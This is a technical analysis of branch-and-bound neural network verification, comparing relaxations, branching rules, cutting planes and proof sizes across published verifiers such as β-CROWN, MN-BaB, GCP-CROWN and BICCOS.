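The experiment used three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10: Base with 3,172 ReLUs, Wide with 6,244 and Deep with 6,756. Each network had 100 properties to verify, taken from a dataset by Lu and Kumar. A property requires the correct class to keep a higher score than one randomly chosen wrong class when the pixels change. Lu and Kumar had adjusted the size of the allowed changes until each problem reached a chosen level of difficulty. All the properties are true, so no search could end early with a counterexample. The time limit was one hour per property.

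Both searches used BaBSR, a rule by Bunel and colleagues, to choose their splits. BaBSR uses Wong and Kolter's fast bound to estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound. It doesn't use the solution of the hull relaxation, so two searches with the same pre-activation bounds at a node should split the same neuron there. The tighter bound then closes branches of the same tree earlier, and the comparison largely avoids the problem of a new relaxation leading to worse splits.

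The table also includes a third method, in which the commercial solver Gurobi runs its own integer-programming search and adds cuts from the hull.

| Network | Method | Mean subproblems | Mean time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Triangle | 68,582 | 827 s | 19% |
| Base | Hull, Active Set | 9,472 | 422 s | 7% |
| Base | Hull cuts, Gurobi | 226 | 3,228 s | 82% |
| Wide | Triangle | 35,877 | 534 s | 12% |
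| Wide | Hull, Active Set | 1,873 | 170 s | 3% |
| Wide | Hull cuts, Gurobi | 101 | 2,501 s | 64% |
| Deep | Triangle | 9,347 | 253 s | 4% |
| Deep | Hull, Active Set | 2,302 | 227 s | 2% |
| Deep | Hull cuts, Gurobi | 435 | 3,339 s | 91% |

Active Set reduced the mean number of subproblems by a factor of 7 on Base, 19 on Wide and 4 on Deep. It ran for only 100 iterations at each node, so it achieved only part of the tightening possible with the hull.

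Tree size depends on the solver even when the relaxation stays the same. De Palma and colleagues also ran an older solver for the triangle relaxation, and it needed 15% to 22% more subproblems than the one in the table. Both solvers stop short of the best bound, at different distances from it.

### Unfinished trees have no final size

Gurobi's search timed out on most properties. It has the lowest node counts on all three networks in the table because it processed so few nodes in an hour. When a search times out, its node count depends on its speed and is only a lower bound on the size of the finished tree.

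Timeouts also affect the comparison between the triangle and Active Set. If each unfinished run counts as a full hour, the 19% of timeouts on Base contribute 684 of the triangle's average 827 seconds. If nodes take about the same time throughout, unfinished trees also contribute most of the triangle's 68,582 subproblems. For Active Set, they contribute about 60%.

The factor of 7 therefore compares recorded node counts, some of them from searches that timed out, rather than finished tree sizes. When both searches time out on a property, the ratio of their counts reflects only their speeds, about 83 nodes per second against 22. When only the triangle search times out, its finished tree would have been larger than the recorded count. This second case must be common on Base, where the triangle search had nearly three times as many timeouts, so the table probably understates the reduction.

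Researchers could instead compare tree sizes only on the properties that both methods solve. All the trees would then be complete, but the comparison would leave out the hardest properties, where a tighter bound may help most.

### Predicting the size of a subtree

De Palma and colleagues also estimate tree sizes during the search, using much the same counting argument as in the simple model of equal gains. If a node's lower bound is −G and recent splits have raised the bound by i on average, they expect a complete subtree with

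2^(G/i + 1) − 1

nodes. With G = 5 and i = 0.5, that is 2,047. For the tighter relaxation, they measure at the root how much it improves the bound, subtract this improvement from G, and keep i the same. An improvement of 2 would reduce the estimate to 127 nodes. The verifier uses these estimates to choose a bounding method for each subtree.

The formula assumes that i stays the same, which is doubtful. Splits may improve the bound less under a tighter relaxation, in which case the formula overestimates how much the tree shrinks.

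With this selection rule, increasing Active Set's iterations from 100 to 600 reduced the mean number of subproblems from 10,449 to 4,806 on Base, from 2,402 to 1,404 on Wide and from 2,710 to 1,062 on Deep. At 1,650 iterations the bounds were even tighter, but the counts rose to 7,485 on Base, 1,635 on Wide and 1,119 on Deep, probably because of the selection rule. The rule uses the Active Set bound only where it is predicted to save more computation than it adds. More iterations make that bound slower, so the rule uses it only on harder subtrees and leaves more of the nodes to the faster triangle bound.

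### Adding joint constraints to the bound

MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, uses PRIMA's joint constraints on small groups of neurons at the nodes of the tree. Mao and colleagues state that all existing branch-and-bound methods bound their subproblems with single-neuron relaxations, but MN-BaB, which appeared two years before their paper, is an exception.

MN-BaB computes bounds by substituting backwards through the network, as CROWN and DeepPoly do. At each layer of ReLUs, it holds a linear expression in the layer's outputs and needs a lower bound on it. It then takes three steps:

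1. Write each joint constraint as g ≤ 0, where g is linear in the layer's pre-activations and outputs. Multiply g by a number γ ≥ 0 and add the result to the expression. As with any dual multiplier, a lower bound on the sum is also valid for the original expression.
2. Replace the outputs with the usual single-neuron lines, whose lower slopes α are adjustable.
3. Add the sign conditions from earlier splits in the same way, each with its own multiplier β, as β-CROWN does.

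The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows the effect of the first step. Its joint constraints include a2 − a1 ≤ 0. Adding γ(a2 − a1) to the output a1 − a2 gives

(1 − γ)(a1 − a2).

For γ between 0 and 1, the best single-neuron lines then give a lower bound of −0.5(1 − γ). This equals the old bound of −0.5 at γ = 0 and the true minimum of 0 at γ = 1.

In a real network, MN-BaB adjusts all the slopes and multipliers together by gradient ascent on a GPU. It computes the pre-activation bounds the same way, except that neurons in a layer share slopes and multipliers to save memory.

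### Choosing splits by multiplier and by cost

BaBSR ignores the joint constraints when it estimates the gain from a split, so it may pick a neuron whose error those constraints have already removed. Ferrari and colleagues designed active constraint score branching (ACS) to take the constraints into account.

After the gradient ascent, a positive multiplier γ indicates that the bound depends on the corresponding constraint. For each neuron, ACS multiplies the neuron's coefficients in the joint constraints by those constraints' multipliers and adds up the products, separately for its output and its pre-activation. The neuron's score is the sum of the absolute values of these two totals. ACS splits the neuron with the highest score, because describing that neuron exactly should tighten the constraints that matter most. The scores need no extra pass through the network, but they are not very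 informative when few joint constraints are active.

Ferrari and colleagues also adjust for the amount of computation a split requires. After splitting a neuron, MN-BaB keeps the pre-activation bounds up to and including that neuron's layer and recomputes those of the later layers, so a split near the input takes more computation than one near the output. Cost-adjusted branching (CAB) divides each neuron's score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations needed for the new bounds. CAB works with any scoring rule, including BaBSR and ACS.

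CAB aims to reduce time, and could accept a larger tree if each node is fast enough to process. The researchers measured its effect only in time. Adding CAB made ACS faster on every property, with an average speedup of around 50%.

### What each part of MN-BaB contributes

To separate these effects, the researchers switched the parts on one at a time. They used two residual networks, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, with the same architecture and 10,340 neurons each. Both had adversarial training, but ResNet6-B's used larger pixel changes and stronger regularisation. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images each version verified, with the average time in parentheses. An attack showed that at most 75 of these images could be verified for ResNet6-A and 71 for ResNet6-B.

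| Joint constraints | Branching rule | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| Yes | None | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| No | BaBSR | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| No | BaBSR with CAB | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| Yes | FSB | 45 (240 s) | 64 (67 s) |
| Yes | BaBSR | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| Yes | BaBSR with CAB | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
| Yes | ACS | 51 (186 s) | 65 (52 s) |
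| Yes | ACS with CAB | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

On ResNet6-B, joint constraints without branching verified as many images as BaBSR without joint constraints, in about a twentieth of the time. Combining joint constraints with BaBSR verified only two more images.

The effect on the number of subproblems was much larger. Joint constraints reduced that number by two to three orders of magnitude on both networks. Replacing BaBSR with ACS reduced it by another one to two orders of magnitude, on about three quarters of the properties for ResNet6-A and on all of them for ResNet6-B. Ferrari and colleagues report these results as ratios for individual properties, without absolute counts.

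Their method handles timeouts better than an average subproblem count does. If both versions prove a property, they compare how many subproblems each needed. Otherwise, they take the lower of the two final bounds and compare how many subproblems each version needed to reach it. This makes unfinished searches comparable, but the ratio may differ from that of finished trees, because a tighter relaxation can sometimes reach the lower bound at the root and still need a large tree to raise the bound above zero.

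This large drop in subproblems raised verified accuracy only moderately. With BaBSR as the branching rule in both cases, joint constraints increased the number of verified images on ResNet6-A from 42 to 47, or about 12%. The paper also mentions a gain of 20%, which matches the increase from 46 to 55 images. That comparison also changes the branching rule from BaBSR to ACS, so the gain can't all be attributed to the joint constraints.

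The largest claimed gain, "up to 28%", matches the results on a third network, ResNet8-A, where β-CROWN verified 18 of 100 images and MN-BaB verified 23. This is a relative gain of 28% and an absolute gain of five percentage points. When BaBSR replaced ACS, with CAB still in use, MN-BaB verified 19, so most of the gain depended on the branching rule. The attack found no adversarial example for 70 of the images, so up to 47 may be robust but unproven.

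Despite having tighter bounds, the version of MN-BaB with BaBSR and CAB verified fewer images than β-CROWN on the two smaller residual networks, 48 against 52 on one and 65 against 67 on the other.

### Do joint constraints help more when splits achieve less?

Ferrari and colleagues argue that joint constraints are most useful on large, weakly regularised networks. Such networks have many unstable neurons, so a single split removes little of the total error. The counting argument supports this, because trees grow deeper when each split gains less.

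The evidence that joint constraints help more on weakly regularised networks is mixed. Adding them to BaBSR verified five more images on the weakly regularised ResNet6-A and two more on ResNet6-B. But without joint constraints, 33 possibly robust images remained unproven on ResNet6-A and only 10 on ResNet6-B, so the constraints settled 15% and 20% of them respectively. The reported reduction in subproblems was two to three orders of magnitude for both networks, with no clear advantage for ResNet6-A.

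A comparison across more networks fits the explanation better. On two small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, ERAN, which combines PRIMA with an integer-programming solver, verified more images than any of the branch-and-bound tools. On the larger CIFAR-10 networks, MN-BaB verified at least as many images as any competitor. ACS also did better than BaBSR there, but slightly worse on the smaller networks. However, these tools differ in much more than their relaxations.

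The number of neurons doesn't explain the results of De Palma and colleagues either. The Wide and Deep networks have similar numbers of ReLUs, but the multivariate hull reduced the mean count by a factor of 19 on one and 4 on the other. The triangle search also had more timeouts on Wide, which makes the two factors hard to compare.

### Smaller trees with the same relaxation

A better branching rule can shrink a tree without any change to the relaxation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) presents BaDNB, a verifier that still uses the triangle relaxation but has a faster solver for the dual problem and a new branching rule, filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB first selects a few candidate neurons using a score that is fast to calculate, then computes quick bounds to see how much splitting each one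 would help.

The paper reports much smaller trees than with earlier hand-written rules, and results comparable to those of Lu and Kumar's trained rule without requiring training. It also reports that BaDNB reduced average verification times by up to a factor of 50, but this figure covers the whole system, including the faster solver, so it doesn't isolate the effect of branching.

FSB did less well inside MN-BaB. With joint constraints on ResNet6-A, it verified 45 images, two fewer than the simpler BaBSR and six fewer than ACS. FSB's scores also ignore the joint constraints, so its more careful estimates may predict improvements that don't appear in the actual bound.

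Li, Song and Li (2026) added a more recent branching rule to the verifier α,β-CROWN in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, and called the result DRG-BaB. When a node stays open, DRG-BaB takes the input that minimizes the linear lower bound from backward substitution. If the real network satisfies the property at this input, the failure comes from the relaxation, and DRG-BaB searches for the neurons responsible.

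For each unstable neuron, the rule measures the distance between the upper line and the true ReLU output at the chosen input. It multiplies this distance by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound and splits the neuron with the highest result. Suppose neurons A and B have equal coefficients, with pre-activation bounds of −2 and 18 for A and −4 and 4 for B. If their pre-activations at the chosen input are 8 and 0, the upper line is 1 above the true output for A and 2 above it for B. The rule therefore splits B, although A has the wider range.

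DRG-BaB ignores neurons for which the bound uses the lower line, because α-CROWN can already adjust the slope of that line. The pre-activation bounds fix the upper line, so only a split or tighter pre-activation bounds can lower it.

Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR and FSB inside the same verifier. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in parentheses.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB | Timeouts (BaBSR, DRG-BaB, FSB) |
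|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) | 3%, 4%, 2% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) | 5%, 4%, 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) | 1%, 1%, 1% |

The Deep results give the clearest measurement because every search finished. With the same bounding method, a better branching rule reduced the mean from 1,699 branches to 8 or fewer. The medians show that most properties needed almost no branching under any rule, so the difference in means comes from a few very large trees.

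On Wide, DRG-BaB had a lower median number of branches than BaBSR but a much higher mean. It needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the properties, but a few difficult properties raised its mean, and it timed out slightly more often. Because the medians are so low and the means so high, one more timeout can change which method appears better.

A poor branching rule can enlarge the tree far more than a tighter relaxation usually shrinks it. When Li and colleagues replaced the coefficients from the bound with gradients of the real network, the mean tree size on Deep rose from 8 to 310,939. The real gradient is zero for a neuron that is off at the chosen input, even if relaxing that neuron adds a large error.

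They also tested a version that counts errors from the lower line. On properties that both versions solved, it averaged 976 branches on Deep, compared with 9 for the normal version. The normal version clearly needed fewer branches, but the exact figures are less certain because the totals in an accompanying table of wins and ties don't match its rows.

### Why visiting order can't shrink a proof

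A verifier must also decide which open node to visit next. A good choice can greatly speed up the search for a counterexample, but if the property is true and the splitting decisions are fixed, the order of visits can't make the finished tree smaller.

Suppose the verifier always computes the same bound at a given node and splits the same neuron there, whatever it has visited before. If the bound at the root is not positive, the verifier must split the root and eventually deal with both children. The same applies to each child and to every node below it. The bounds and splits therefore determine the whole tree, and the visiting order only determines when each node gets its turn. (A verifier that learns new constraints in one part of the tree and uses them in another doesn't satisfy this assumption.)

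When a property is false, the search stops at the first counterexample. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, therefore built a verifier, Oliva, that first visits the nodes that seem most likely to contain one, judging by their depth and lower bound. A very negative bound suggests a counterexample, especially deep in the tree, where relaxation error can explain less of it. One version of Oliva always follows this order, while the other sometimes chooses randomly early in the search in case the order is misleading.

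The researchers tested Oliva on 690 problems with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The baseline used the same bounds and splitting rule but visited nodes in the order they appeared. On false properties, the first version of Oliva had a median speedup of about 2.5 times on the Base network and 3 times on Deep. On true properties, both versions took about as long as the baseline, as expected from the argument. The median speedup over all networks was 2.2 times, and the largest on any problem was about 80 times.

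*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* compares Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems. Oliva found more counterexamples (44 versus 7) but proved fewer properties (284 versus 364). The shortfall in proofs probably comes from differences in how the two tools compute bounds, since visiting order doesn't explain it.

The same paper introduces BMiner, which tries to skip nodes rather than compute a bound after every split. It estimates from the bounds so far how many more splits a path needs, makes them all at once, and checks the result. It then searches backwards or forwards for where the bound first becomes positive. This relies on the bound rising along each path. α,β-CROWN doesn't guarantee this because it optimises its slopes only approximately, but on the five test networks the bound fell in at most 3.4% of steps from parent to child.

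For true properties, skipping can avoid just under half of a tree's bound computations at best, because just over half the nodes of a finished tree are leaves and each leaf still needs a positive bound. BMiner's better version reduced average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. On some problems it was up to 17% slower, because it had split too far and had to go back.

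## When is a tighter bound worth its cost at every node?

A branch-and-bound search takes as long as the number of nodes multiplied by the average time per node. A bound that takes r times as long to compute therefore saves time only if it reduces the number of nodes by a factor of more than r. Removing one level from every path halves the tree, so the bound has to remove more than log2(r) levels. If it takes 20 times as long, it has to remove more than 4.3. Removing five levels makes the tree 32 times smaller and shortens the search by 37.5%, while removing four makes the tree only 16 times smaller and lengthens the search by 25%.

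Both outcomes occur in the sum of 20 independent maxima, where an intermediate relaxation halves the errors of the triangle relaxation. Suppose the triangle relaxation takes one millisecond per node and the intermediate one takes 20 milliseconds.

| Margin | Nodes, triangle | Time | Nodes, intermediate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,097,151 | 35 minutes | 2,097,151 | 11.7 hours |
| 2.25 | 131,071 | 131 s | 8,191 | 164 s |
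| 2.75 | 65,535 | 66 s | 2,047 | 41 s |

By the earlier counting argument, halving the errors saves roughly as many levels as the margin divided by the gain from one split. If the tighter bound takes 20 times as much computation per node, the margin must therefore be more than four times that gain for the bound to be worth using.

If the tighter bound takes r times as long per node, it can't reduce the total time when the looser bound needs fewer than r nodes, because every tree has at least one node. Work that the verifier does only once, such as preparing cuts at the root, is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves over the whole tree.

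The experiments by De Palma and colleagues fit the rule. A node took about 3.7 times as long with the multivariate hull as with the triangle relaxation. The hull therefore saved much more time on the Base network, where it reduced the number of nodes sevenfold, than on Deep, where the reduction was fourfold.

### Why β-CROWN can afford large trees

β-CROWN takes the opposite approach, with looser single-neuron bounds and far more nodes. Its multipliers for the splits need little computation. For example, take a node where f = x + 0.5, x lies between −1 and 1, and an earlier split requires x ≥ 0. Backward substitution alone ignores the split and gives a bound of −0.5. Subtracting βx from f, for any β ≥ 0, can't raise f where x ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the difference is also valid for f. With β = 1, x cancels and the bound is 0.5, the exact minimum.

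These calculations consist of the same matrix operations at every node, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of nodes at once.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared β-CROWN with other methods on 100 properties of the Base network, with a limit of one hour per property. The speeds in the table are the mean number of branches divided by the mean time.

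| Method | Mean time | Mean branches | Branches per second | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with a linear-programming solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Multivariate hull, Active Set | 382 s | 12,005 | 31 | 7% |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds | 336 s | 8,523 | 25 | 3% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 1,759 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 634 | 0% |

β-CROWN recorded 17 times as many branches as the hull-based search but processed them 56 times as fast, so it took about a third of the time. The ratios are rough, because some of the results come from earlier papers and different machines, the methods choose their splits differently, and the counts include unfinished trees.

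β-CROWN's speed also depends on having enough open nodes to fill a batch. On Deep, it needed only 41 branches on average and processed about seven per second. Start-up work probably took most of the time there, and a small tree leaves much of the processor idle. The cost ratio r is therefore not a fixed property of two bounds, since the cheap bound becomes cheaper per node as the tree grows.

### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

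The last method in the table, GCP-CROWN, adds general cuts to β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues noticed that integer-programming solvers sometimes needed little or no branching to quickly settle properties on which the best neural network verifiers timed out. The solvers' bounding methods are slow, but their cuts are strong and can connect neurons several layers apart.

A cut in GCP-CROWN may involve the pre-activation, output and on/off variable δ of neurons in any layer. As with a split, the verifier gives each cut a non-negative multiplier and adjusts it by gradient ascent. Backward substitution normally leaves out δ, because the triangle's sloping side is a weighted average of two inequalities, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with weights that make δ cancel. If a cut adds another δ term, GCP-CROWN changes the weights so that the δ terms still cancel. If no weights can do this, it sets δ to 0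 or 1, whichever gives the lower value.

The cuts come from the commercial solver CPLEX, with its branching switched off. CPLEX works only on the root problem, so its cuts are valid at every node of the tree. It runs on the CPU while the search runs on the GPU, so a slow solver doesn't delay the search. The search runs as plain β-CROWN until the first cuts arrive, then adds new ones as CPLEX finds them. GCP-CROWN also visits the nodes with the highest bounds first, which leaves the difficult ones until stronger cuts are available.

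On Base, GCP-CROWN processed branches at about a third of β-CROWN's speed but needed 81 times fewer, far more than the roughly threefold reduction required to break even. Most of the time saved, however, comes from three of the 100 properties, on which β-CROWN timed out. These account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average. On the other 97, β-CROWN averaged about 10.5 seconds, while GCP-CROWN averaged 4 seconds over all 100.

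The oval21 benchmark is harder. An attack had shown that at most 27 of its 30 properties could be true. GCP-CROWN verified 23 in an average of 145 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, which contains β-CROWN, had verified 11 in the 2021 competition. MN-BaB, which uses joint constraints at every node, verified 10. Gurobi with tight pre-activation bounds verified 15, which supports the view that the specialised tools lacked strong cuts.

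### Turning a closed node into a cut

On networks with millions of parameters, CPLEX could not solve the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search tree instead.

For example, let y2 = max(x1, x2) and y3 = max(y2, x3), with all inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the verifier must prove that y3 stays below 1.4. Neuron 1 is on when x1 is larger than x2, and neuron 2 is on when y2 is larger than x3. The verifier splits neuron 1 first, then splits neuron 2 in the half where neuron 1 is off.

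1. **Infer.** With both neurons off, the output is x3, which is at most 1, so the node closes. A counterexample would need at least one of the neurons to be on, which gives the cut δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1.
2. **Strengthen.** The verifier drops the condition on neuron 1 and computes the bound again. The output is still x3 when neuron 2 is off, so the property still holds. The shorter cut is δ2 ≥ 1.
3. **Reuse.** In the other half, neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is unsplit. The triangle's upper bound there is 1.5, so the node was open. The cut fixes neuron 2 as on, the output becomes x1, and the node closes without another split.

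The finished tree has three leaves instead of four. If strengthening always finds the shortest cut, a depth-first search in this order needs d leaves for the maximum of d inputs, compared with 2^(d−1) for the triangle without cuts.

In general, suppose a closed node has a set P of neurons fixed as on and a set Q fixed as off. The cut is

(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Only the combination at the closed node violates it, as long as every δ is 0 or 1.

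Without strengthening, the cut would be useless in the same tree. When neuron 1 is on, δ1 = 1, so δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1 already holds. The cut also holds already at every other open node, because each must differ from the closed node in the state of at least one split neuron, which is enough to satisfy the cut.

These cuts also differ from CPLEX's in that they can exclude real inputs. The cut δ2 ≥ 1, for example, removes those for which x3 is the largest. This is safe because the verifier has already proved the property for them. But a bound computed with the cut covers only the remaining inputs, so it may lie above the true minimum over the whole region.

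BICCOS can't test every way to shorten a cut. It keeps the neurons whose split conditions have positive multipliers, because the bound depends on them. It scores each of the others by how much the bound rose when the verifier split it, and drops those with the lowest scores. In the experiments, BICCOS tried once per closed node to remove half of the conditions, and only during the first 40 rounds of branching. It can also merge cuts. For example, δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 ≤ δ2 imply that neuron 1 is off.

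BICCOS searches level by level because nodes near the root have few conditions and therefore give cuts with few terms. It may also begin by growing several shallow trees with different splits. A cut from one tree can help in the others even if it hasn't been strengthened. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

### Which cuts help on which networks

The table compares β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN with CPLEX's cuts, and the basic version of BICCOS, which uses only its own cuts and a single tree. For each method, it gives the share of properties verified, the mean time and the mean number of nodes visited. The last column gives the upper limit that attacks establish on the share verified.

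| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s, 63,810 | 48.5%, 4.8 s, 28,559 | 47.5%, 4.9 s, 18,614 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%, 0.8 s, 1,566 | 54.5%, 3.8 s, 18,271 | 55.0%, 7.0 s, 26,609 | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s, 18,106 | 49.0%, 10.1 s, 17,310 | 52.0%, 8.2 s, 9,804 | 65.0% |
| OVAL, 2022 selection | 66.7%, 23.3 s, 36,299 | 83.3%, 32.1 s, 13,182 | 73.3%, 18.8 s, 10,589 | 90.0% |
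| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 15.5 s, 1,886 | 59.5%, 19.3 s, 1,884 | 62.5%, 12.7 s, 1,465 | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 28.9 s, 907 | 67.0%, 31.6 s, 809 | 70.0%, 13.9 s, 903 | 78.5% |

Each method's node counts cover only the properties it verified by branching, and that set differs between methods. On CNN-A-Mix-4, both cut-based methods visited many more nodes than β-CROWN on average, probably because they also finished some difficult properties on which β-CROWN ran out of time. The averages therefore don't give a ratio of computation per node.

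On the OVAL networks, CPLEX's cuts worked better than BICCOS's. GCP-CROWN, which uses CPLEX's cuts, verified 25 of 30 properties with about 5,600 cuts per property, while basic BICCOS verified 22 with about 150. A version that combines both kinds of cuts verified 26. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, CPLEX supplied no cuts, so GCP-CROWN performed about as well as β-CROWN, with some extra overhead. BICCOS verified six more properties than β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and five more on TinyImageNet, out of 200 each. These gains are useful but modest, and the number of nodes hardly changed on TinyImageNet.

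The added work also takes little time. Strengthening took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties, and growing several trees took another 2 to 10. This work can't save time on a property that β-CROWN settles in a second, but it does no harm if the only aim is to finish within a time limit of several minutes.

### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

Joint constraints can also be selective. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, apply them to only a few neurons at a time, and only before branching starts. Their method, PMNR, adds four steps to DeepPoly's initial bounds:

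1. Score every unstable neuron by fixing it in each of its states and estimating the resulting output range. This adapts a rule for choosing splits.
2. Select the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
3. Derive inequalities that link the selected neurons. PMNR computes each inequality separately for every combination of neuron states and keeps the weakest limit, which is valid for all of them.
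4. Solve linear programs with these inequalities to tighten the bounds on neurons throughout the network.

PMNR repeats the procedure up to ten times. It keeps the groups of neurons small because the number of sign patterns for the inequalities rises from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. The tree starts from the tighter bounds, but the verifier, Marabou, uses ordinary DeepPoly at later nodes. The time per node therefore hardly changes, and PMNR is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes at the root.

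Shmuel and Katz tested it on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours per question. For comparison, they built a version that applies joint constraints to nearly all unstable neurons.

| Joint constraints at the root | Questions settled | Mean time when settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 751 s |
| Selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

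Of the 99 additional questions that PMNR settled, 65 came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the count rose from 33 to 98. On another network, PMNR settled no more than plain DeepPoly. The full version did best on a network with products and a softmax function, where it settled all 36 questions and PMNR settled only 29, so a small selection is not always enough.

Each network had between 280 and 800 hidden neurons, and most used leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative input through. The researchers also built the full version themselves. They leave comparisons with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work, so the results don't show whether selecting a few neurons would beat PRIMA's faster hull computations.

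### The bounds that competition tools use

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how seven tools performed on 25 benchmarks, using machines of equal cost.

| Place | Tool | Bounding method | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Single-neuron bounds with optimised slopes, plus cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS | GPU |
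| 2 | NeuralSAT | Network abstraction and linear programs, with learned conflicts | GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope | CPU |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes, with splits on inputs and neurons | GPU |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets, from rough approximations to exact analysis | GPU |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes and DeepPoly-style bounds | CPU |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling, without a sound bound | CPU |

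(Zonotopes are the symmetric polytopes behind DeepZ's bounds. Star sets describe the possible values of a layer with linear constraints.)

None of these descriptions includes computing joint hulls of small neuron groups at every node. The winner uses a GPU to compute bounds that are quick to obtain, and tightens them selectively. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input region and tightens pre-activation bounds during the search. They report that it can reduce problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of certain controllers.

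The tools also change methods with problem size. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can use an integer-programming solver with tight pre-activation bounds. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, while the CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. But parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because some VGG-16 properties allow just one pixel to change.

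The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, since the tools also differ in their splitting rules, supported network types and hardware. Under the scoring rules, a correct answer earned the same number of points whether it took a second or the whole time limit, and the limits for a benchmark could total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 properties. These rules favour tools that settle difficult properties just before the time limit over tools that are fastest on average.

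### A fast search can leave a large proof

Processing more nodes per second on a GPU reduces search time but does not make the proof smaller. On Base, β-CROWN took about a third as long as the hull-based search but recorded 17 times as many branches. If the verifier stores the tree as a proof, every leaf needs its own certificate.

Storing a certificate with one four-byte multiplier for each of Base's 3,172 ReLUs would take roughly 13 kilobytes per leaf. A tree with 208,000 nodes has about 104,000 leaves, so its proof would take about 1.3 gigabytes. A tree with GCP-CROWN's 2,581 nodes would need about 16 megabytes, plus the multipliers for its cuts. Real certificates could be much smaller if most multipliers are zero, or much larger if the proof must also justify new pre-activation bounds at each node.

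Proofs can have many leaves even for small networks. The Marabou proofs for aircraft collision avoidance averaged about 12,900 leaves, but recording them slowed the verifier only slightly. The time a verifier spends writing a proof is therefore a poor guide to the proof's size.

The break-even rule also applies to storage, with bytes in place of seconds. If a tighter bound doubles the size of each certificate, the proof becomes smaller only if the number of leaves falls by more than half. The time needed to find the bound doesn't affect the proof's size, so a relaxation that is too slow for the search may still be useful for the proof, especially if several people will check it. A verifier could find the tree with a fast bound and then try a tighter one at nodes near the root. If the tighter bound is positive at a node, that node can become a leaf and the subtree below it can be removed.

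Cuts reduce the number of leaves, but each cut needs its own proof. For a BICCOS cut, the multipliers from the bound that justified it can serve as the proof, just as multipliers do at any other leaf. BICCOS may use earlier cuts when it strengthens a new one, so a checker would have to verify them in order. A cut exported from CPLEX is only an inequality, so the checker has to prove it again or trust the solver unless the verifier also records how CPLEX derived it.
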